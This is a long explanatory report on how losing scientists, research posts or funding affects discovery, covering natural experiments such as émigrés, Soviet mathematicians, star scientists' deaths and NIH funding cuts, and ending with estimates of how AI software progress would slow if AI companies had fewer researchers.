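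Losing scientists at first reduced output about four times as much as losing the same share of buildings. But the figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much output usually varies, so they can't be used to tell whether losing 10 percent of the scientists reduced output by more or less than 10 percent.

Some equipment is much harder to replace than a building. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, note that laboratories can readily buy basic equipment. In an earlier version of their study, which used fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly. Those who lost instruments or materials they had built up for a particular line of research continued to produce substantially less. The bombing results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a laboratory with a unique instrument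 or collection closes.

### Émigré chemists and American patents

Many of the scientists dismissed in Germany continued their careers abroad, so other countries gained part of what Germany lost. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (*Persecution and Escape*, 2022) found that dismissed Jewish academics were more likely to emigrate if they had professional ties to people who had already left in 1933 or 1934. Those without such ties were less likely to escape, so some of Germany's loss was probably a loss to the whole world.

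Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger measured part of the American gain in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). They compared patents by US inventors in the émigré chemists' fields with patents by US inventors in the fields of other German chemists. After the émigrés arrived, patenting by US inventors rose 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The increase came mainly from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, and established inventors did not become more productive.

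The increase in total American invention was probably smaller than 31 percent, because some of the newcomers would otherwise have invented things in other fields. The study also did not subtract what Germany lost. But the patent office does not limit how many patents it grants, so a field could expand without pushing anybody out. American mathematics had much less room to expand when Soviet mathematicians arrived in the 1990s.

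### Soviet mathematicians and fixed posts

For most of the Soviet period, the government restricted contact between Soviet and Western mathematicians, and the two groups specialised in different subjects. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied how their arrival affected American mathematicians.

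The émigrés were unusually productive and widely cited. Borjas and Doran's figures imply that the 8.6 percent of Soviet mathematicians who emigrated had written about 15 percent of the group's papers between 1978 and 1991 and received about a third of its citations. Those who went to the United States published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for American mathematicians.

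Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities, such as differential equations, with those in subjects that few Soviets had studied, such as statistics. In the ten subjects that Soviets dominated most, Soviet émigrés soon wrote roughly 12 percent of the papers that established mathematicians published in the United States.

Some Americans welcomed the new ideas. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. After 1990, the share of Americans' citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled.

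After Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, the Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive. They wrote almost a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited 10% worldwide. Young mathematicians in the affected subjects were more likely to stop publishing, and many of those who changed jobs moved to weaker universities. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés did not write fewer highly cited papers, but they did not write more either.

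Borjas and Doran estimate that the arrival of Soviet émigrés had a slightly negative overall effect on students. Students whose supervisor was an émigré went on to publish more than other students did, but only about 3 percent of students had such a supervisor, and students with American supervisors in the affected subjects published less.

To find the effect on total output, Borjas and Doran predicted how much the Americans would have published if no émigrés had come. For 1992 to 1999 they extrapolated from earlier careers, and for 1992 to 2008 they used a model fitted to the whole period.

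| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Written by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Written by émigrés in the US | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from prediction | −236 | +284 |
| 95 percent margin of error | ±371 | ±326 |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers roughly made up for the missing American ones, with no evidence of a large increase in the total. The figures for the 1990s support this conclusion. If the émigrés had displaced nobody, the total would have been 371 papers above the prediction. It was 236 below, and the margin of error is too small to explain the difference.

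The evidence for the longer period is much weaker. The total was 284 papers above the prediction, or about two thirds of the number the émigrés wrote. The margin of error is so wide that the émigrés may have increased the total by nothing or by as many papers as they wrote.

A shortage of posts explains much of the displacement. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time mathematicians in American departments that award doctorates rose by only about 2 percent, from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell in the leading departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American universities, and all refused. With so few new posts, a department that hired an émigré usually had one fewer place for an American.

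Journals had limited space too. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, mathematicians in Soviet-style subjects lost more output where more émigrés had settled, and where mathematicians published more in international journals. Ten countries are too few to separate these effects reliably. Competition for journal space could mean that paper counts understate what the émigrés added. Borjas and Doran cannot tell whether mathematicians who stopped publishing had run out of publishable results or could not find a journal to accept them.

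Since the number of posts hardly changed, these results are better evidence about replacing researchers than about adding or removing posts. Abolishing 336 posts could have harmed mathematics much more than losing the 336 émigrés and refilling their jobs.

### Newcomers after a star's death

A scientist's death can create opportunities for others in the field, unlike the arrival of a rival, which reduces them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked. They compared these subfields with about 31,000 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. They grouped papers by subject matter, so a subfield could include people who had never worked with the eminent scientist or cited that scientist's papers.

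After a star's death, former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they would have otherwise, while everyone else published about 9 percent more. Because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, the total rose by about 5 percent, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The gap between the two groups widened with time, and after five years the newcomers' additional papers fully offset the collaborators' decline.

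This total leaves out the star's own papers. If the star used to write more than about 5 percent of a subfield's papers, the subfield produced less after the death than before, even counting the newcomers' papers.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or nothing in the subfield before. Their work was not inferior, as the growth was largest among the most highly cited papers. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the star.

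Stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH panel that reviews grant applications, and only three had edited a journal. The influx came mainly after the deaths of the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders seem to have entered when the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group, but those differences were not statistically significant.

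Most of the newcomers were already working in other subfields, and the study did not measure what those subfields lost when they moved. A star scientist's death also did not shrink the NIH budget, so other scientists could win the grants that the star would have received. A funding cut, by contrast, would remove the money that allows newcomers to enter. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where very large teams do most of the work.

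### When the First World War broke off contact

Scientists can lose the benefit of each other's work even when nobody leaves research. Iaria and Waldinger (2016), in *Frontier Knowledge and the Creation of Ideas*, studied the collapse of international science during and after the First World War. Scientists on opposing sides lost contact during the fighting, and the victors then boycotted scientists from Germany and its allies. For a British chemist who had relied on German research, the effect was almost the same as if the best German chemists had stopped working.

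The version published in 2018, with Carlo Schwarz as a third author, compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination. The fall was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

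Military service and wartime shortages also reduced research, but the comparison removes their effect if they hit both groups equally. For the same reason, it does not show how far world science fell behind. But it shows that the best researchers contribute more to a field than their own papers, because other people's work depends on getting their results quickly.

### Why some losses were larger than others

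A field's output can fall by a larger proportion than its number of researchers when those who leave are exceptional. Such researchers produce a large part of the field's output, as the Soviet émigrés did, and the people who relied on their ideas become less productive after they leave. The deaths in *Superstar Extinction* are the clearest example, because each one reduced the output of dozens of people. Germany also lost some of its leading scientists, but Waldinger's estimates cannot be directly compared with the share of scientists dismissed.

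Discovery can slow by less than the share of researchers removed, or hardly at all, when other researchers can take over their posts, grants and problems. Outsiders did so after leading biologists died, and Soviet émigrés did so when they took jobs that Americans would otherwise have held. In both cases, the field kept the posts and money that supported the work.

These natural experiments suggest that the harm to a field depends on whether its leading researchers stay and whether anyone has the money to take over from those who leave. They do not show that a field can lose a tenth of its posts with little harm, because most cuts differ from all of these events. Cuts usually remove some ordinary researchers along with the posts and grants that would have supported replacements.

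## What does cutting research funding do to later discoveries?

The most detailed forecasts of how a funding cut affects later discoveries concern the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *How Changes to Funding for the NIH … Would Affect the Development of New Drugs* (2025), a letter to members of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) focused on the money that the NIH gives outside researchers, mostly at universities, for preclinical research, which comes before trials in humans. The CBO estimated that a permanent 10 percent cut to this funding would eventually reduce the number of new drugs reaching the market by about 4.5 percent, or two a year out of about 44.

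The loss would build up slowly. The number of drugs ready for a first human trial would take 12 years to fall by the full 4.5 percent, and a drug then needs about seven more years to win approval. The CBO expects one fewer drug in the first decade, nine fewer in the second, and 20 fewer in the third and every later decade. That is a loss of 30 drugs out of about 1,300 over the first 30 years. Counting new drugs after ten years would show almost no effect, even if laboratories had been making fewer discoveries since the first year.

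A 10 percent cut to the whole NIH would do more harm than this, because the estimate leaves out the NIH's own laboratories, training programmes and clinical trials. The CBO expects less money for trials to reduce the number of new drugs sooner, but has not estimated by how much. Its model also counts every drug equally, whether it cures a disease or slightly improves on an existing drug.

### Does a 4.5 percent loss mean diminishing returns?

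The NIH pays for only part of preclinical research, and companies pay for much of the rest, so cutting the NIH budget by 10 percent reduces total research effort by less than 10 percent. Losing 4.5 percent of new drugs from such a cut, an elasticity of about 0.44, is therefore not clear evidence of diminishing returns.

The CBO's spending figures allow a rough estimate of how much total effort would fall, which the CBO did not calculate. The NIH spent $43 billion on research and development in 2020. About 80 percent of that was for preclinical research, and about 80 percent of all NIH research money went to outside researchers, so outside researchers received roughly $27.5 billion for preclinical research. Companies spent about $40 billion on preclinical research in 2022. Outside researchers funded by the NIH accounted for about 41 percent of the combined preclinical spending, or 37 percent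 if the total includes the NIH's own laboratories.

Cutting their funding by a tenth removes about 4 percent of all preclinical spending. If the number of new drugs were proportional to that total, it would also fall by about 4 percent, which is close to the CBO's estimate. The estimate is therefore compatible with no diminishing returns.

This calculation is crude because the spending figures come from different years and the share for outside researchers covers all NIH research, not just preclinical work. It also leaves out charities and other governments, which pay for preclinical research too. Including them would make the NIH's share smaller, and the 4.5 percent loss of drugs would then be larger than the percentage fall in total spending.

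The calculation also treats a dollar from the NIH and a dollar from a company as interchangeable. They probably are not, because the NIH pays mostly for basic research, while companies concentrate on turning such research into products. Suppose instead that drug development needs both, and that the number of new drugs is proportional to

N^0.44 · C^0.56

where N is NIH spending and C is company spending. Doubling both still doubles the number of drugs, so there are no diminishing returns to research as a whole. The table shows the percentage of new drugs lost under each assumption if companies do not change their spending.

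| Cut in NIH funding | NIH and company money interchangeable | Drug development needs both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 | 4.5 |
| 40 percent | 16 | 20 |
| 90 percent | 37 | 64 |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for a small cut, but it matters a great deal for a very deep one, because companies would run short of basic science to develop. The members of Congress had also asked about cuts of 35 to 38 percent, but the CBO declined to give a figure. The largest fall in the NIH's budget in recent history, before adjusting for inflation, was 5 percent in 2013, so there is little past evidence of what a cut seven times as large would do.

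Even the estimate for a 10 percent cut has two weak points. The CBO does not know whether the projects that lost funding would have been more or less likely than average to lead to a drug, since that depends on how the NIH carried out the cut. It also expects a 4.5 percent loss of drug candidates to mean a 4.5 percent loss of approved drugs, but one of the studies it relied on gives reason to doubt this. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a review of research on NIH funding, that study, by Margaret Blume-Kohout, found that diseases that received more NIH money had more early trials, but not reliably more late-stage ones. If the candidates that extra funding produces tend to fail, losing them would reduce the number of approved drugs by less than 4.5 percent.

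### What the last grants to win funding produce

Funders tend to give more money to research that already looks promising, so well-funded fields might have produced more discoveries even without the extra money. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015, final version 2019) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. Expert panels, each covering one kind of science, rank the applications they receive. The NIH's institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then fund applications in rank order until their money runs out.

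Suppose a panel on cell signalling ranks two applications about equally, one on cancer and the other on heart disease. If the heart institute has received many highly ranked applications from other panels that year, its money may run out before it reaches the heart disease application, while the cancer institute funds the cancer one. Research on cell signalling in cancer then gets extra money through luck rather than quality.

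Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls, and data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005, to compare research areas with equally good applications. An additional $10 million for an area led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two to three grants. Over half of the patents mainly concerned diseases other than the one funded. The 2.3 figure accounts for research that companies might have given up because the NIH was already paying for it.

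The windfalls came from grants just above the funding line, which a small cut would probably remove first. The results therefore let us compare marginal grants with average ones. The average area received $47 million a year, and the table shows its patents divided by that sum.

| Company patents counted | Average per $10 million | Added by another $10 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that cite the area's NIH-funded research | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.73 |
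| All those on related subjects | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.44 |

These ratios are elasticities. The 0.44 in the bottom row matches the CBO's figure, which is partly based on this study, and has the same defect, because the average includes patents that companies would have obtained without the NIH. The top row leaves out most of those patents and suggests that a marginal grant produces about three quarters as much as an average one. Patents that cite NIH research also depend on the companies' own work, so the returns to all research together may diminish less than this ratio implies.

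Few of these patents lead to a medicine. If the roughly eight patents on a typical drug all contribute equally, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that another $10 million produces about 0.004 approved drugs, or one for every $2.4 billion. By that estimate, cutting a tenth of the NIH's spending on outside preclinical research, about $2.75 billion a year, would eventually reduce approvals by about one drug a year, whereas the CBO estimates a reduction of two. Azoulay and colleagues' drug estimate is imprecise because they could link only 332 drugs to NIH grants.

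The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists on either side of the funding line and reported in 2011 that winning a standard NIH research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. This comparison may understate the effect of funding, because many of the scientists who were turned down probably got money by applying again or finding another sponsor. If the NIH's whole budget shrank, more scientists would be competing for the other sponsors' money.

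Young scientists may have fewer alternatives. In another study, which Sampat describes, Jacob and Lefgren found that winning an NIH postdoctoral fellowship increased a scientist's publications and chance of remaining active in research. Cutting fellowships may therefore reduce the number of future researchers in a field as well as the work being done now.

### If the NIH had been 40 percent smaller

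In 2025 President Trump proposed cutting the NIH's annual budget from about $48 billion to about $27 billion. Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat responded by asking which existing drugs were linked to research that a much smaller NIH would not have funded. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, they used the NIH's priority lists to identify the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants from 1980 to 2007, which they called "at risk". They then searched for links to these grants in the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs, which people often take as pills, approved between 2000 and 2023.

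The table shows how many drugs have each kind of link, using figures from the MIT article and the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

| Link between drug and research | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges support from the grant | 40 | 14 |
| A patent cites a paper that the grant funded | 331 | 286 |
| At-risk research makes up at least a quarter of citations | n/a | 65 |

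The 286 drugs are 51.4 percent of the total, but this does not mean half of all new drugs would have been lost. Companies cite papers partly for legal reasons, to show what was already known when they applied for a patent. Another scientist might have made the same discovery with other funding.

The share is high partly because patents cite many papers. If a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers, and the at-risk grants are a random 40 percent of all grants, the chance that at least one of the papers came from an at-risk grant is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. The actual figure, 286 out of 331, is 86 percent. By the same arithmetic, a random tenth of grants would be linked to about a fifth of all 557 drugs, but the CBO expects a 10 percent cut to reduce the number of new drugs by only 4.5 percent.

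The 65 drugs that drew more heavily on at-risk research are more likely than the others to have been lost without it, but citation counts can't show which papers were essential. A drug might have depended on the only paper its company cited, or on none of a dozen.

The study also leaves out possible losses of vaccines, gene therapies and other biologic drugs, as well as medical devices and surgical techniques. It does not follow longer chains of discovery, in which one NIH-funded finding makes possible another that leads to a drug. The leukaemia drug Gleevec, whose patents cite at-risk research, came from a long chain. Its developer, Brian Druker, told Fierce Biotech in *'Alternative history' of the NIH* that it depended on the discovery of the abnormal protein that drives the disease. That discovery depended on methods for staining chromosomes, mapping genes and copying them. Because such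 a drug needs every discovery in the chain, a deep cut could reduce the number of drugs by a larger percentage than it reduces funding.

The lowest-ranked grants do not seem to have been wasted. Clancy reports in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the team found no evidence of lower quality where there were links to at-risk grants. Reviewers' scores predict later impact across the full range of funded grants, but a re-analysis cited by Sampat found them less informative near the funding line. A small cut that removes the lowest-ranked grants may therefore do almost as much harm as a random cut of the same size. A 40 percent cut would also remove grants that reviewers had rated much more highly.

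Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis seriously "even if they don't take it literally". He expects cuts made now to start affecting medicine in about 15 years.

### Smaller grants or fewer grants

A funder can save the same amount by giving every researcher less money or by supporting fewer researchers. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) compared the grants and papers of 12,720 academics in Québec to see how output varies with funding per person. The table shows the elasticity of papers with respect to funding, before and after excluding the 2 to 4 percent of researchers who affected the results most.

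| Field | All researchers | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 |

If these elasticities were causal, cutting every health researcher's funding by 10 percent would reduce papers by about 3 to 4 percent. In the natural sciences and engineering, the loss could be from 3 to 9 percent. Excluding a few outlying researchers in those subjects raised the elasticity for highly cited papers from 0.24 to 1.22, which changes the result from steeply diminishing returns to increasing returns.

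Many of the outliers had received very large grants. The 20 best-funded health researchers had 27 times as much money as their colleagues on average, but published only six times as many papers. Many of the best-funded scientists and engineers were deans or heads of department, and Mongeon and colleagues suggest that other people may have used much of the money. The sample also includes about 2,600 researchers with no grants. Zero has no logarithm, so the estimates depend on how the study handled these researchers.

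Mongeon and colleagues caution that their results do not show cause and effect. Good researchers win more grants, which makes money look more productive than it is, while grants that reward past achievements make it look less productive. They also cite Nag and colleagues, who studied 720 American bioscientists and calculated that a laboratory with a 10 percent larger budget publishes 7.5 percent more papers.

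If returns to money per researcher diminish, making every grant 10 percent smaller should reduce the number of papers less than ending a random tenth of them. This has limits, because an experiment may be impossible below a certain budget. In Québec, output in health and the social sciences rose most steeply with funding up to about 50,000 Canadian dollars a year, so cutting grants that were already small would probably reduce output most.

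Some researchers could use additional money far better than others. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. Professors who expect to achieve more with additional funding should be willing to give up more salary for it, so their answers indirectly measure productivity. By this measure, researchers at the 90th percentile within broad fields were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th.

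Bertolotti and colleagues estimate in their model that moving existing money and time to the researchers who would use them best could increase scientific output by about 160 percent. They equate this gain with the effect of a budget increase of about 40 percent under the present distribution. These figures are hard to reconcile, because they also assume that a researcher with twice the money and time produces only twice as much. They describe their estimates, which rely on professors' responses to hypothetical offers, as upper bounds.

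If money is even half as badly distributed as this, the damage from a cut depends heavily on whose grants end. A funder could lose very little by cutting grants to researchers who have more money than they can use well, but Bertolotti and colleagues found it difficult to predict who had too much and who had too little.

The terms of a grant also affect the research it produces. Sampat describes a study that compared NIH-funded scientists with similar scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for longer and lets them change projects. The institute's scientists produced more highly cited papers, but also more failures. A funder that responds to a cut by making grants shorter and more restrictive could therefore lose more good research than it would from the cut alone.

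### The grant terminations of 2025

The Trump administration's grant terminations extended beyond the projects that reviewers had ranked lowest. By May 2025, it had reportedly ended more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. Universities responded by pausing hiring, delaying clinical trials, and shrinking or closing laboratories. In written testimony to a House committee, Ginexi (2026) stated that the government had terminated or frozen thousands of grants since January 2025, and that infectious disease and vaccine research had lost a disproportionate number.

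A cut that targets a subject removes strong projects along with weak ones, unlike a marginal cut. It may also end the grants of the colleagues best able to take over the work, which a random cut is less likely to do. Ending a project halfway is also wasteful, because much of the money has already been spent and there may be no usable result. Ginexi warned that a proposed rule would let political appointees end any NIH grant without cause, including one for a clinical trial that had already enrolled patients.

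The NIH also gave fewer new grants. The number of researchers who won an R01, its standard research grant, fell 24 percent, from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* (2026). The success rate fell from 26 to 19 percent for researchers within ten years of their graduate degree, and from 27 to 20 percent for established ones. The early-career rate fell partly because more early-career researchers applied.

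Another cause was a change in how the NIH pays for grants (Moynihan, 2025, *Alert*). The NIH used to pay for most grants one year at a time, but the administration required it to pay for many in full at the start. A five-year grant of $400,000 a year then takes $2 million from the first year's budget, enough to start five such grants under the old system. The number of grants can recover once the NIH has finished paying for older ones year by year, but until then it starts fewer projects with the same budget.

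Even a short interruption in funding can have lasting effects on a laboratory's staff. The Good Science Project reports that when laboratories with a single R01 grant waited 30 days or more for its renewal, their graduate students and postdocs became more likely to have no job later, at the university or elsewhere.

These figures measure grants and jobs. The effect on discoveries will take longer to appear, because papers from the terminated projects would have come out over several years. On the CBO's timetable, even a permanent cut that began in 2025 would barely change the number of new drugs before the mid-2030s.

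Congress rejected the administration's plan for 2026. President Trump again asked for deep cuts to health agencies for 2027, and Faust (2026) wrote in October, in *The President's 2027 Budget*, that Congress would clearly refuse again. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health funding bill on November 16, but by early December Congress had not agreed on a final budget. The temporary law that funds the NIH expires on December 11, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding. The foundation says negotiators have not settled whether the final budget will limit the administration's power to delay or redirect the money.

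## How much would AI progress slow with fewer AI researchers?

If AI companies lost half their researchers at random but kept all their computers, AI software might at first improve only about 11 percent more slowly. The slowdown is small partly because salaries are perhaps a third of what these companies spend on research, and computing power is most of the rest. The 11 percent estimate also depends on λ, which forecasters have mostly had to guess for AI. They have better evidence about r, which determines how far behind the field eventually ends up.

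### How forecasters estimate r

Forecasters usually measure progress in AI software by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer needs only a third as much computing power to train a model to the same level of capability.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, does this for computer algorithms in general. The median efficiency gain across many kinds of algorithm was 28 percent a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. That makes r about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution.

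The method relies on efficiency having grown at a steady rate. When research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Here g_A and g_R are the growth rates of efficiency and effort.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this to leading AI companies. They count three inputs to research: staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI models that help with the research. They weight each input's growth by its share of spending, because a company that spends well will buy each input until another dollar on staff adds as much as another dollar on compute. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 percent.

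Staff numbers at these companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Based on these growth rates, Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples every year, as efficiency does, which puts r at about 1.

The growth rate of efficiency is the least certain number in this calculation. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If effort triples each year, r would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The growth rate of effort may also have changed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now more than tripling each year and efficiency is growing more slowly than effort, r is below 1.

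*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper by Tadepalli, reaches almost the same value from different data. It measures the rate of decline in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, combines this with estimates based on training, and divides the result by the growth of staff alone. It then compares this value with earlier estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

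| Source | Subject | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software | n/a | 1–4 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, no growth in hardware | n/a | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software, no growth in hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
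| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | 1 | n/a |
| Tadepalli | Leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the chess estimate uses a detailed record of progress over time. For computer vision and three other kinds of software, Epoch AI estimated r using a single average growth rate of efficiency for each, and measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. All four central estimates were above 1, but none by a statistically clear margin.

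Forethought's August estimate is an example of how much such numbers can depend on judgment. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's value of 1.4 for computer vision and doubles it to 2.8, because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper. It raises the figure to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing in its scenario, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen as software approached its limits.

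The estimates also differ in what they count as effort. Forethought's 1.2 is the return to researchers' thinking alone. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is the return to staff and compute together, so if staff are a third of the total, the return to staff alone is about a third. If companies permanently had half as many researchers as planned but all the planned compute, software would in the long run be about 21 percent below where it would otherwise have been with a return of a third, and about 56 percent below with a return of 1.2. Part of this gap exists because Forethought counts gains in capability as well as efficiency.

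### Why r does not reveal λ

Steady growth in the US economy reveals only the ratio of λ to β, and Tadepalli notes that data on AI have the same limitation. An r of 1 is consistent with a λ of either 1 or 0.4, but halving all research effort, including compute, would immediately slow progress by 50 percent if λ is 1 and by 24 percent if it is 0.4.

An experiment could separate λ from β. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, or save money by using AI agents in place of the staff. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make if only their researchers doubled, if only their compute doubled, and if both doubled.

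Until someone runs such an experiment, forecasters mostly use values of λ between about 0.4 and 0.7. The bottom of this range is close to the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish. Forethought uses 0.6, based on the general argument that adding people to work in parallel cannot always make up for having less time. Its simulations vary the combined effect of λ and labour's share of research. If that share stays at one half, they cover values of λ from 0.3 to 1.2, which is a reasonable range given how little is known about λ.

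The top of the range comes from a thought experiment in Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares an AI company of 4,000 people with one of 800 and one of 200,000. The comparison roughly corresponds to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these sizes to allow generously for crowding in the largest company, and did not estimate the λ values from data.

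It makes sense for λ to be lower in larger companies. If λ were 0.4 at every size, a company of 4,000 would achieve as much as 400 similar people working two and a half times as fast, which is believable, but also only as much as one such person working 28 times as fast, which is too little to be believable.

### Halving the staff

The 11 percent figure combines a λ of 0.5, near the middle of the range, with the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for salaries, about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff (L) and compute (E) can replace each other moderately well, research effort is proportional to

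L^(1/3) · E^(2/3)

Halving L lowers effort to 0.5^(1/3), or 79 percent of its former level. Raising that to the power λ gives 89 percent, so progress slows by 11 percent. The slowdown would be 9 percent if λ were 0.4 and 15 percent if λ were 0.7.

The loss is larger if compute is a poor replacement for people. The table keeps λ at 0.5 and varies the elasticity of substitution, a standard measure of how easily one input replaces another. The elasticity is 1 in the first column, 0.5 in the second, and 0 in the third. At 0, compute cannot replace people at all, so each researcher who leaves makes a fixed amount of compute useless.

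| Cut in staff | Moderate substitutes: slowdown (%) | Poor substitutes: slowdown (%) | No substitution: slowdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 50 percent | 11 | 13 | 29 |
| 90 percent | 32 | 50 | 68 |

Whether compute is a moderate or a poor substitute for researchers hardly affects the slowdown from a small cut in their number, but it matters a great deal if 90 percent are removed, because a few hundred people would then have to find good uses for computers that thousands had used.

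A company that lost staff could also spend the saved salaries on chips. If salaries are a third of the budget, halving the staff frees a sixth of the budget, enough for 25 percent more compute. If compute can moderately substitute for researchers, progress would then slow by only about 4 percent. One company could do this more easily than the whole industry, since a rush to buy chips would raise their price.

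An 11 percent slowdown in software progress would slow overall AI progress by less than that, because developers also improve their models by training them with more compute. Forethought assumes that software has recently provided half of all progress. On that assumption, overall progress would slow by between 5 and 6 percent if training compute kept growing as before.

These losses are for researchers removed at random. A company that lost its best people would slow more.

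### Companies with fewer or slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment uses three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equal to running 10 million Nvidia H100 chips for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading AI company | Everybody world-class |

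NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers that each think 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that anyone who agrees should also expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

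Conversely, someone who thinks AI companies could lose most of their researchers with little effect should doubt that adding a huge number of automated ones would achieve much.

SlowCorp's progress is slower mainly because its employees think slowly, and less because it has fewer of them. In Forethought's model, having a fifth as many researchers would make software progress 1.6 times slower, while having researchers who think at a fiftieth of the speed would make it seven times slower. Both changes together would make it about 11 times slower, which is close to Greenblatt and Lifland's guess even without counting the difference in ability. Cutting NormalCorp from 4,000 employees to 800, with no other change, would slow its software progress by about 38 percent.

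Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why losing labour might hurt more than gaining it helps. People cannot start and finish much in a single week. SlowCorp lacks the few outstanding researchers who may matter most, while AutomatedCorp may have far more of them than it needs. And a company that has balanced its spending on people and chips is like a wheat farm with the right amounts of land and water. Taking away nearly all the water would ruin the crop, but adding a hundred times as much would hardly help.

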